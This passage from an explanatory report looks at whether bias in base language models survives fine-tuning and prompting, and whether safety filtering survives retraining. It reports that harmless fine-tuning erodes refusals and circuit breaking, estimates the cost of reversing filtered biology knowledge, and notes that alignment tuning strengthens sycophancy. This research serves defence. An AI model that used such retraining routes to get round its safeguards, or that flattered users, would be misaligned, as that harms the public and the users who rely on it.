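RoBERTa improved the most, and Schick and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on more biased text and could recognise bias more easily. But it started with more bias than either BERT model and still had more after the correction. For sexual orientation, the correction made all three models slightly worse. The models also differ in other ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of the biased text. Even if Schick and colleagues are right, exposure to that text made RoBERTa's bias easier to reduce but didn't make the corrected model less biased than the BERT models.

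The mechanism proposed by Li and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, because it applies to concepts that are too rare in the training data to get a clear direction of their own. Open abuse can be that rare in filtered text, so adding some may help. The association between nurses and women is already common, so more examples would probably strengthen it without making it easier to find.

The results of all these comparisons may not hold for much larger models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, Li and colleagues used around 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train each model, several million times fewer than Mohri estimates for a leading model. A much larger model is trained on more abusive text in total, even if that text is a tiny share of its data, and it has more room to store each concept separately. It might therefore recognise toxicity well without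 any added 4chan posts, in which case adding them would make the base model more abusive for little benefit.

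## Whether bias in the base model survives adaptation

A base model may link nurses with women, but a deployer's later training could weaken that link or stop it from affecting the task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the contrary view that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining pass into the systems adapted from it and do harm there. A weaker version is that the base model determines most of the harm.

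If bias in the base model survives adaptation, debiasing that model helps every application built on it. If adaptation mostly overwrites what the base model learned, a recruitment firm gains little from debiasing the base model and would do better to correct its own data.

### Two classifiers built on RoBERTa

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. One version predicted people's occupations from their online biographies, using over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations with the pronouns removed. The other detected toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

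They measured application bias in the biographies by the ratio

*true positive ratio = share of "she" biographies classified correctly / share of "he" biographies classified correctly*.

A ratio of 1 means the classifier is equally accurate for both. For surgeons, it was 1.3 times as likely to be right about a "he" biography, a ratio of about 0.77. For the comments, the measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless ones containing each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

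They measured intrinsic bias with sentences like "she is a nurse":

*intrinsic bias* = ln( *P*(she | nurse) / *P*(she) ) − ln( *P*(he | nurse) / *P*(he) ),

where *P*(she) is the probability of the pronoun when the occupation is hidden. Suppose that the word "nurse" raises the probability of "she" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of "he" from 0.5 to 0.25. The intrinsic bias is then ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, and zero would mean that the occupation made no difference. For the identity terms, they had the model complete sentences about, say, a gay person and scored how negative its likeliest words were.

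Steed and colleagues then changed the base model and fine-tuned it again. They added random noise to its word vectors, or removed the gender direction from them at up to 50 times the normal strength. In the most drastic test, they replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

These changes greatly altered the intrinsic bias but hardly affected the application bias in the biographies. The model without pretraining classified fewer biographies correctly (80.4%, compared with 86.3%), but its bias followed almost the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. In the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64. Skipping pretraining slightly reduced the typical bias there but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay".

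A regression then compared the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data:

ln(*true positive ratio*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *intrinsic bias* + *β*₂ × *share of "she" biographies* + adjustments for the model and the sentence template.

If the base model were mainly responsible, *β*₁ should be larger than *β*₂, but *β*₂ was larger. The table gives the estimates for both tasks.

| Task | Change | Application measure |
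|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 10% more "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data | True positive ratio 6.5% higher |
| Occupations | Intrinsic bias lower by 0.3 | True positive ratio 0.5% higher |
| Toxic comments | 10% more toxic mentions of a group in the fine-tuning data | False positive rate 6.3% higher |
| Toxic comments | Base model more negative about a group by one standard deviation | False positive rate 3.7% higher |

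A drop of 0.3 in intrinsic bias is large, about as much as the debiasing method achieved for nurses. The base model seems to matter more for toxicity, although the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable.

Occupations with more intrinsic bias did tend to have more application bias (a correlation of 0.43). Steed and colleagues attribute this mostly to similarities between the pretraining data and the biographies. Web biographies describe nurses and surgeons much as other web pages do, so RoBERTa could learn the same associations from either source. The test without pretraining shows that the biographies are enough to produce the bias, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining.

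### Why balancing the examples did not help

Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by discarding biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation until both pronouns were equally common. With pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern of bias stayed almost exactly the same, with a correlation of 0.94, although the earlier figures suggest that a deployer should be able to correct the classifier this way.

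They also deleted every comment in the toxicity data that mentioned an identity term. In a model without pretraining, this removed almost all of the old pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but in the pretrained model most of it remained (0.93). The pretrained model flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because people on the web often use it as an insult. So a deployer who removes a prejudice from the fine-tuning data may still get it from the base model.

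Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT and found a better way to clean the biographies. Even without pronouns, a biography can reveal a person's gender through words like "mother". They searched BERT's vocabulary for words with vectors close to those of "he" and "she", then deleted the 75 closest from the fine-tuning data. Bias fell for every occupation, even in the pretrained model. But deleting identity terms from the toxicity data again failed to help a pretrained model, so the title is too strong. Their search also relied on BERT's own gender associations, and a deployer might have more trouble finding such words with a base model that had lost those associations.

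### Corrections and political leanings that carry over

Two other groups changed the base model and found that the effects did survive fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) applied a correction for bias while fine-tuning RoBERTa on one dataset, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another dataset without any correction.

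One of their corrections stops a classifier from relying on the names of groups. For each such word *w* in a text, they measured *φ*(*w*), the change in the model's prediction when the word is removed, and trained the model to minimise

*classification loss* + *α* × Σ *φ*(*w*)²,

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If removing "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowered the predicted chance of hate speech from 0.7 to 0.1, *φ* would be 0.6 and the penalty 0.36*α*.

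They applied this correction to a model trained on posts from Gab, a social network, then fine-tuned the model on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The resulting model did not flag 81% of harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group, compared with 73% for a model trained only on Stormfront. Applying the correction directly to the Stormfront data raised the figure to 84%. The uncorrected model's results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

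In another test, correcting for bias on one set of tweets made a classifier for a second set slightly better at not flagging harmless African American English (81.2%, compared with 78.8%), while correcting the second classifier directly didn't help. But correcting for gender bias in predicting occupations didn't reduce bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. On that task, the final model was slightly more biased than one without the extra training. Correcting several biases at once gave unstable results.

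Jin and colleagues trained the whole network on tasks related to the final one, which may explain why their corrections lasted better than changes to word vectors. They did this after pretraining, so their results support correcting a model before release but provide little evidence about filtering the pretraining data.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing changes to that data. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, then fine-tuned every version identically to detect hate speech and misinformation. Most versions' scores on a political questionnaire shifted only slightly. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

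The versions had similar overall accuracy at detecting hate speech but differed by target, as these percentage scores show.

| Extra pretraining text | Hate against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against Christians | Against white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
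| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning versions were also each stricter about misinformation from outlets with the opposite leaning. The differences in the table are at most two percentage points, but they remained after fine-tuning on more than 76,000 labelled examples. A toxicity filter would not have prevented them, because Feng and colleagues had already removed hateful text from the political corpora.

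They suggest using the effect deliberately. A team that wants to detect white supremacist posts could continue pretraining on text from communities that criticise white supremacy, which would make the choice of pretraining data depend on context. Combining models with different leanings also worked, reaching 90.2% accuracy on one hate speech test, compared with 88.8% for the best single model. But a deployer then has to train and run several models.

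### Measuring the same bias twice

A weak link between intrinsic and application bias could mean that bias fades in adaptation, or that the two measurements are of different things. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the most popular intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word *w*, it calculates

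*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to male words − average similarity of *w* to female words.

WEAT then compares these values for two sets of words, such as career words and family words. Suppose "engineer" has a similarity of 0.35 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, while "kitchen" has 0.18 and 0.30. Their values of *s* are 0.15 and −0.12, and the gap of 0.27 suggests a stereotype. The full test adds up the values in each set and divides the difference by a standard deviation.

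Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made word vectors more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors, and built applications on them. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between the vectors' bias, as measured by WEAT, and the applications' bias. The clearest link was in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but only with one of the two methods for making vectors. In hate speech detection, switching methods could reverse the bias even when the tweets stayed the same. The classifier's precision was ten percentage points higher for hate against men than for hate against women with one method, and four points lower with the other.

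Later work suggests that mismatched measurements explain part of this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that when both measures used the same words, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced a biased pronoun system. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a strong correlation that disappeared when the researchers measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset from the one used for the task.

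A developer's score for intrinsic bias is therefore a poor substitute for testing the CV sorter itself. But the low correlations are only weak evidence that a base model's biases are harmless, since some of the correlations are low because of the choice of words and datasets.

### Models that deployers only prompt

All these studies used word vectors or small models trained further for each task. Many deployers now adapt models only by writing prompts, as did most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this form of adaptation on Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

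They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. In some, such as "The mechanic called the secretary because she was late", the pronoun could refer to either person, while others have only one possible answer. They first compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two occupations, then asked it a multiple-choice question about the same sentence. Both times, they measured bias for an occupation as the difference between how often the model picked it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. Using the same measure for both avoided the mismatch in earlier work.

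The pattern of bias across 40 occupations barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.94, even when the prompt included worked examples or told the model to reason step by step. In a separate test of question answering, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) had already reported a strong correlation for gender, even when the prompt told the model to be fair or biased.

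A high correlation doesn't mean that the bias stayed the same size. If three occupations have biases of 40, 20 and −30, and prompting halves them to 20, 10 and −15, the correlation is still 1. The average bias fell in some cases, as these percentages for two Llama 3 models show.

| Model and sentences | From the model's probabilities | From a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, either answer possible | 46.0 | 48.7 |
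| 8 billion parameters, one answer possible | 27.7 | 7.3 |
| 70 billion parameters, either answer possible | 38.4 | 17.1 |
| 70 billion parameters, one answer possible | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The smaller model used stereotypes about as much as before when a sentence didn't give the answer, but much less when it did.

Prompts written to reduce bias worked inconsistently. Asking the smaller Llama model to explain and reconsider its answers made it slightly more biased. Replacing key terms with neutral placeholders and then asking again with the original terms cut that model's average bias from 27.8% to 5.7%, but disrupted the old pattern much less in the other three models. Telling the smaller Llama model that most people in a job defy the stereotype (that most flutists are men, for example) cut its bias to 9.3%. A deployer who uses this last method has to know the stereotype in advance and put a false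 statement in the prompt.

Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it isn't surprising that the model keeps its preferences when asked about the same sentences in a new way. Their results therefore don't overturn those of Steed and colleagues, whose models learned from hundreds of thousands of new examples. But they do mean a deployer who only writes prompts can't assume that adaptation will remove a base model's stereotypes.

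They also compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The correlation was at least 0.98, and average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon, so instruction tuning left most of the gender bias in place.

### What happens when someone debiases a newer model first

Correlations can't show what would have happened with a less biased starting model. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested this by debiasing Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 before fine-tuning them to make predictions about people's income, employment or credit. Their method uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and trains the model to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities. The measure of intrinsic bias is

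*gap* = | *P*(stereotyped answer) − *P*(other answer) |,

after scaling the two probabilities to add up to one. The method cut the average gap in Llama from 0.560 to 0.059, and by at least 85% in the other two.

After fine-tuning, the debiased models were fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons, with no significant loss of accuracy. But the gains were much smaller than the change in intrinsic bias. On the income and employment data, differences in error rates between the sexes fell by only about 4–11%. On the much smaller credit dataset, debiasing made Llama considerably less fair on two of the three measures. In the earlier work on RoBERTa, large changes to the base model also led to small changes in the application. Adding corrections during fine-tuning or use often helped further, though not for every model and dataset.

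Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the influence of the base model from that of later training by training two base models, Olmo and T5, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions. A deployer or developer who changes only the later data may therefore keep much of the base model's pattern of bias. The biases tested included stereotyping, but most did not concern social groups.

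Some biases barely appear until later training brings them out. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never changed their answers to follow a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. Training the models to be helpful assistants made the internal pattern behind this behaviour three to five times stronger. A filter on the pretraining data would have no obvious target, and a developer who tested only the base model would miss the problem.

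### From associations to decisions

A stereotype can also survive in a model without affecting its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest membership of the elite in Chile. Given a surname, each model divided 100 points among universities or schools of different status that the person might have attended. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones, and the difference for Gemini was 62 points.

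The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, which were identical except for the applicants' names. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other three showed a clear and sizeable preference for elite names. The correlation across models between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.20, though eight models are too few to rule out a strong link.

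This seems to contradict *Bias after Prompting*, but the tasks differ. Each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, while many of the sentences about mechanics and secretaries contained nothing that could settle the answer. Stereotypes may matter most when a model has little other evidence. A landlord's tool given only a tenant's name and income could then be at greater risk of bias than an admissions tool given a full application. The test covers only surnames and social class in one country, so it can't show that these models are free of bias by race or sex.

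### Whether systems that share a model fail the same people

An error in one CV sorter may cost an applicant one interview. If every employer's sorter makes the same error about the same person, that applicant may get no interviews at all. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it by

*H* = share of people whom every system fails / (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …).

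Suppose three employers' sorters each misjudge 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would misjudge 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the applicants, or one in a thousand. If all three actually misjudge the same 20 in a thousand, *H* is 20. A value of 1 means there are no more shared failures than chance would produce. *H* can detect shared failures that wouldn't show up in each employer's own accuracy figures.

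Bommasani and colleagues first used credit and census records to test the effect of sharing training data. They trained systems for different tasks either on records of the same people or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing the records generally led to more shared failures, although the systems' average error rates hardly changed. The effect was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where *H* stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only group averages could therefore miss a person whom every system had failed.

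Sharing a base model had a less predictable effect. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than systems built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of captioned images. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the systems trained from scratch learned the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training protected against this.

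The method of adaptation also mattered. Keeping the base model fixed and training only a small classifier on top led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model. The same was true of text classifiers built on RoBERTa, although there the researchers could compare outcomes only for men and women as groups, not for individuals. But a method that changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters did about as well as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters doesn't explain the result.

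They didn't test prompting, which also leaves the base model fixed. Employers who all prompt the same model might therefore share more failures than employers who each fine-tune it on their own data, but we can't safely infer this from results on earrings and film reviews. Testing it would require matching the same applicants' results across several employers. Privacy rules may prevent that, and employers often don't disclose which model their software uses.

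## Whether safeguards last when a model is adapted again

When a recruitment firm fine-tunes a model on CVs to change how it processes them, the training can also change how the model responds to a request for a racist joke, and the firm is unlikely to test for that. The Llama 2 approach, in which the developer leaves abuse in the training data and corrects the model afterwards, therefore works only if the correction lasts through whatever changes the next organisation makes to the model.

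### Who can retrain the model

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that small open models became more willing to carry out harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and answers. From the internal activity of a Llama 3 model, the researchers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly as before. The model seemed to recognise the harm but had become more compliant in general. An ordinary toxicity filter can't find the examples responsible, because they contain nothing toxic.

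A company that keeps a model on its own computers can take steps against the loss of safeguards. Some providers let customers upload data, then train and host the adapted model themselves. Such a provider can screen the examples before training, as Zhang and colleagues propose, and monitor requests and answers afterwards. If a correction fails, the provider can repair or withdraw the model.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this. Nobody can recall a released model, and the University of Oxford says this worries many governments. *Deep Ignorance* describes suppression after training as plausibly effective only where people use a model through interfaces that the developer monitors. Users of open models have undone such safeguards within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one update to the model's parameters).

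### Leaving dangerous biology out

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether a safeguard lasts longer if the developer builds it in before training. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data, using a published set of harmless but closely related material as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

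A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. The team accepted that many of these would be harmless. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final part of pretraining and kept the harmless ones, such as advice to cover your mouth when you cough. This roughly halved the share removed at that stage, from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

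The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format, and between chance and the unfiltered model's score on the multiple-choice questions. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

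The team then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens from the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. O'Brien, who co-led the work, reports that scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had lasted less than a tenth as long. Training on Wikipedia text, which is closer to what an ordinary deployer might do, left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The same harmless training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a chosen subject.

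Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. *Deep Ignorance* points out that it could be an advantage in a model available only through a company's own interface, because the provider could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. A clinic could then get back some of what a filter had removed without waiting for the next model. This would probably work better for facts, which fit in a prompt, than for a dialect or a style of abuse, which a model learns from thousands of examples.

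### How much resistance is enough

Ten thousand steps is a long test by the standards of earlier research, but it is not a great obstacle, because someone equipped to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. The team thinks good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the published test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

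Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They estimate that anyone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. But they assume that training on 300 million tokens would restore the lost ability, and O'Brien reports that the models were still well short of it at that point. The true cost is presumably higher, but perhaps not by enough to deter anyone with the data.

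Their own experiments concern models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, and the models got worse at predicting viral proteins while doing about as well as before on others. This drop in performance grew with model size, up to three billion parameters. However, further training on the missing proteins reversed almost all of it, and cost no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. A specialised model of this kind is small, so retraining it takes little computing.

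A developer can strengthen a filter by also training the model against the removed subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical pages from their data, again as a harmless stand-in, and kept some of them for a second purpose. An ordinary training step changes the parameters *θ* to reduce the loss *L*. Once every 50 steps, they took a step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

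ordinary step: *θ* → *θ* − *η* × (gradient of *L* on the filtered text)

suppression step: *θ* → *θ* + *cη* × (gradient of *L* on medical text),

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, *η* is the step size and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning here means a correction that tries to erase the subject after pretraining.

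| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the requirement from roughly the length of one novel to the length of twenty. Filtering single tokens, as Rathi and Radford proposed, only about doubled it. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, even though the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model. Suppression did little extra damage to biology, the most closely related subject they wanted to keep.

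These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict the wording of medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer specialist questions. A model probably learns the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. Neither study therefore gives a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

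As with Rathi and Radford's filter, a stronger safeguard also hinders legitimate users. If the safeguard is twenty times harder to undo, it may also be twenty times harder for a clinic to retrain the model, unless the developer offers approved customers an unfiltered version.

### When to introduce safety data

Some safety methods leave material out of pretraining. Maini and colleagues instead added rewritten harmful pages, refusals and a harm tag. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when this text first appears.

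The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with text judged safe, and they introduced the added material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They measured how often the models went along with harmful requests at three stages, the last after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They generated answers both in the ordinary way and with the search program that steers away from the harm tag. The table shows which starting points produced the safest models.

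| Stage | Ordinary generation | Search that avoids the tag |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |

The entry for ordinary generation after mathematics training is the least certain because Sam and colleagues report the best start inconsistently. They give it as about 20% in their discussion of the results, 0% or 20% beside the chart, and between 20% and 60% in their summary. 20% is the only value consistent with all three.

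The model trained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, with ordinary text generation. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model may need to learn about abuse before anyone can correct it well, and it is a reason not to give the makers of the children's tutor a base model trained without any unpleasant text. The added text did no visible harm to general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained with the added text from the start scored highest.

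Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs to understand language and the world before it can learn safety lessons properly, while the tag works best when the model has had long practice linking it with harmful text. Starting earlier also means the model sees more safety text in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are partly mixed. But models did not get steadily safer with more safety text, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

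Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with their suppression steps, keeping the number of steps the same. Starting late made the medical knowledge harder to restore, but this advantage shrank as models grew. At 521 million parameters, starting immediately gave about 85% as much resistance as starting at 60%, with less damage to biology and general knowledge. The best starting time, which only the developer can choose, may therefore shift again in models hundreds of times larger.

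### Clean pictures, unsafe outputs

*No Safe Dose* tests filtering followed by harmless fine-tuning in image models. The researchers trained versions of the same model on collections of about eight million pictures, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe. They generated 10,000 images with each version and had a classifier judge them. Then they fine-tuned every version on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four separate classifiers had all rated safe.

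| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe outputs after pretraining | Unsafe outputs after safe fine-tuning | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

Fine-tuning on safe images brought the cleanest model almost to the level of a model that was trained on 5% unsafe images and not fine-tuned. Filtering still helped, since the order of the models stayed the same, but the gap between the cleanest and most contaminated models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

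The rates are high because nine in ten of the prompts were written to draw out unsafe pictures. With ordinary prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of images as unsafe regardless of the training data, which is roughly its error rate. Users who make ordinary requests therefore gain nothing from the filtering, and those who try to get round it may still succeed.

The exact figures also depend partly on chance. When the team trained the clean model five times from different random starting points, its average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. The 8.7-point rise is larger than that spread, but chance could partly explain why the cleanest model appears to lose the most.

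Missed images don't explain the unsafe outputs from clean data. When the researchers removed every picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%, and it was higher with real photographs. They think the model combines harmless parts into unsafe scenes, much as Kale and colleagues' models put glasses on blonde people. Replacing the component that processes the prompt with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, but safe fine-tuning then raised it by about nine points too.

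The increase probably occurred because fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, so more of them counted as unsafe. If so, the image models became more capable, whereas Zhang and colleagues' language models became more obedient. A deployer who was only trying to improve a product could run into either problem and would have to test for both.

### Removing knowledge and removing attitudes

Filtering protected well against expert biology but poorly against unsafe pictures, and results for toxic text are closer to those for pictures. *Deep Ignorance* retested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered data and found that they did not consistently resist deliberate retraining better than unfiltered models. In what it calls speculation, the paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness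 or obedience, which require no special knowledge. Nobody has yet filtered both kinds of material from the same corpus and compared how long the effects last.

The image results offer some independent support. Removing unsafe pictures from the training data clearly reduced generated nudity and sexual content, which a model has to see to draw accurately. It had little consistent effect on hateful scenes or self-harm, perhaps because context can make a picture hateful even when every object in it is ordinary.

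Stereotypes probably belong with the tendencies, but this is a further inference because none of these studies measured them. Suppose that 300 documents in a million explain a dangerous procedure and 50,000 link nurses with women. A filter that catches 95% of the first group leaves 15 documents. Catching 95% of the second would mean deleting 47,500 documents, most of them unobjectionable. If a recruitment firm later trains the model on CVs, they are unlikely to contain the dangerous procedure, but they will almost certainly show more women than men working as nurses. The firm could therefore restore the stereotype without noticing. Steed and colleagues' classifier learned nearly the same pattern of bias from biographies alone.

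The line between knowledge and attitudes is not sharp. A slur with an obscure origin is both specialised knowledge and a way to express contempt. Some corrections to attitudes also last, at least partly. Jin and colleagues' correction for the names of groups survived a second round of fine-tuning, and Sam and colleagues report that the text added by Maini and colleagues made models much more robust after harmless fine-tuning. Early teaching may have a more lasting effect on a model's attitudes than withholding material.

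Models may also be able to work out the removed facts themselves. One reader of O'Brien's summary objected that a clever enough model could do this from general science, and that preventing it would mean either removing all the model's knowledge of physics and chemistry or crippling its reasoning. Wu made a similar prediction about racist essays, expecting filters to become less effective as models improved. So far, larger models have lost more from filtering, in both the protein experiments and Rathi and Radford's work on medicine. But the largest model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, and none could reason nearly as well as the leading models of late 2026, so the objection still stands for those models.

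## Who sets the rules for each use, and what the law requires

Whoever sets a rule for one use needs to understand that use, and needs data to test the rule on, money, and a reason to do the work. Developers and deployers each have only some of these things. A developer knows which filters it ran and can run different ones, but it may not know that a recruitment firm is using its model to sort surgeons' CVs. The firm knows its applicants, but it has probably never seen the training data and may have no one on staff who can test a language model for bias.

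### What each approach costs

Suppose that pretraining a model costs *P*, adapting it to one task costs *a*, finding and correcting the bias in one use costs *c*, and building and testing a filter costs *f*. For *n* uses, the totals are

separate pretraining for each use: *n* × (*P* + *f* + *a*)

one base model, corrected in each use: *P* + *n* × (*a* + *c*)

one fixed filter: *P* + *f* + *n* × *a*.

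The table uses invented costs of *P* = 100, *a* = 2, *c* = 3 and *f* = 5, with 20 uses.

| Approach | Total | Who pays for the work | Who loses if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 2,140 | Each deployer | That deployer and the people its system affects |
| One base model, corrected in each use | 200 | The developer for pretraining, each deployer for its own corrections | People affected by any system that nobody corrected |
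| One fixed filter | 145 | The developer, which passes the cost on to all its customers | Deployers that needed the removed text, and their users |

Most deployers cannot afford to pretrain their own model. A defence ministry might pay for a large one, but the clinic and the tutor's makers could not. Removable modules would lower the cost, since Roland and colleagues got 16 versions of a model from one training run, but the developer would have to offer them.

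The fixed filter is the cheapest option here, and it costs less than correction in each use whenever *f* is smaller than *n* × *c*, which is 60 in this example. But testing the filter against a second, unfiltered model of full size would raise the total from 145 to 245. The formula also omits the cost of further correction after filtering. Filters leave most stereotypes in place, so the recruitment firm would still have to pay *c*.

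The total of 200 for a shared base model assumes that all 20 deployers test their own systems. A firm that never tests its CV sorter saves 3, and it has little commercial reason to test because the errors mainly harm the surgeons whose CVs are misfiled. Firms in the same trade could reduce *c* by sharing tests, but someone would still have to write the first one.

### Dividing the work when the developer doesn't know the use

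Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, asked what anyone can reasonably require of companies when fairness depends on the setting and the company supplying the model doesn't know what that will be. They decided against a general duty to remove bias from models and training data, because researchers don't yet know enough about how bias in a base model affects the systems built on it, and because removing it can make a model less useful. For example, some old American property deeds contain clauses that bar people of certain races from owning or living in a home. A model debiased to avoid racist language might no longer be able to find those clauses.

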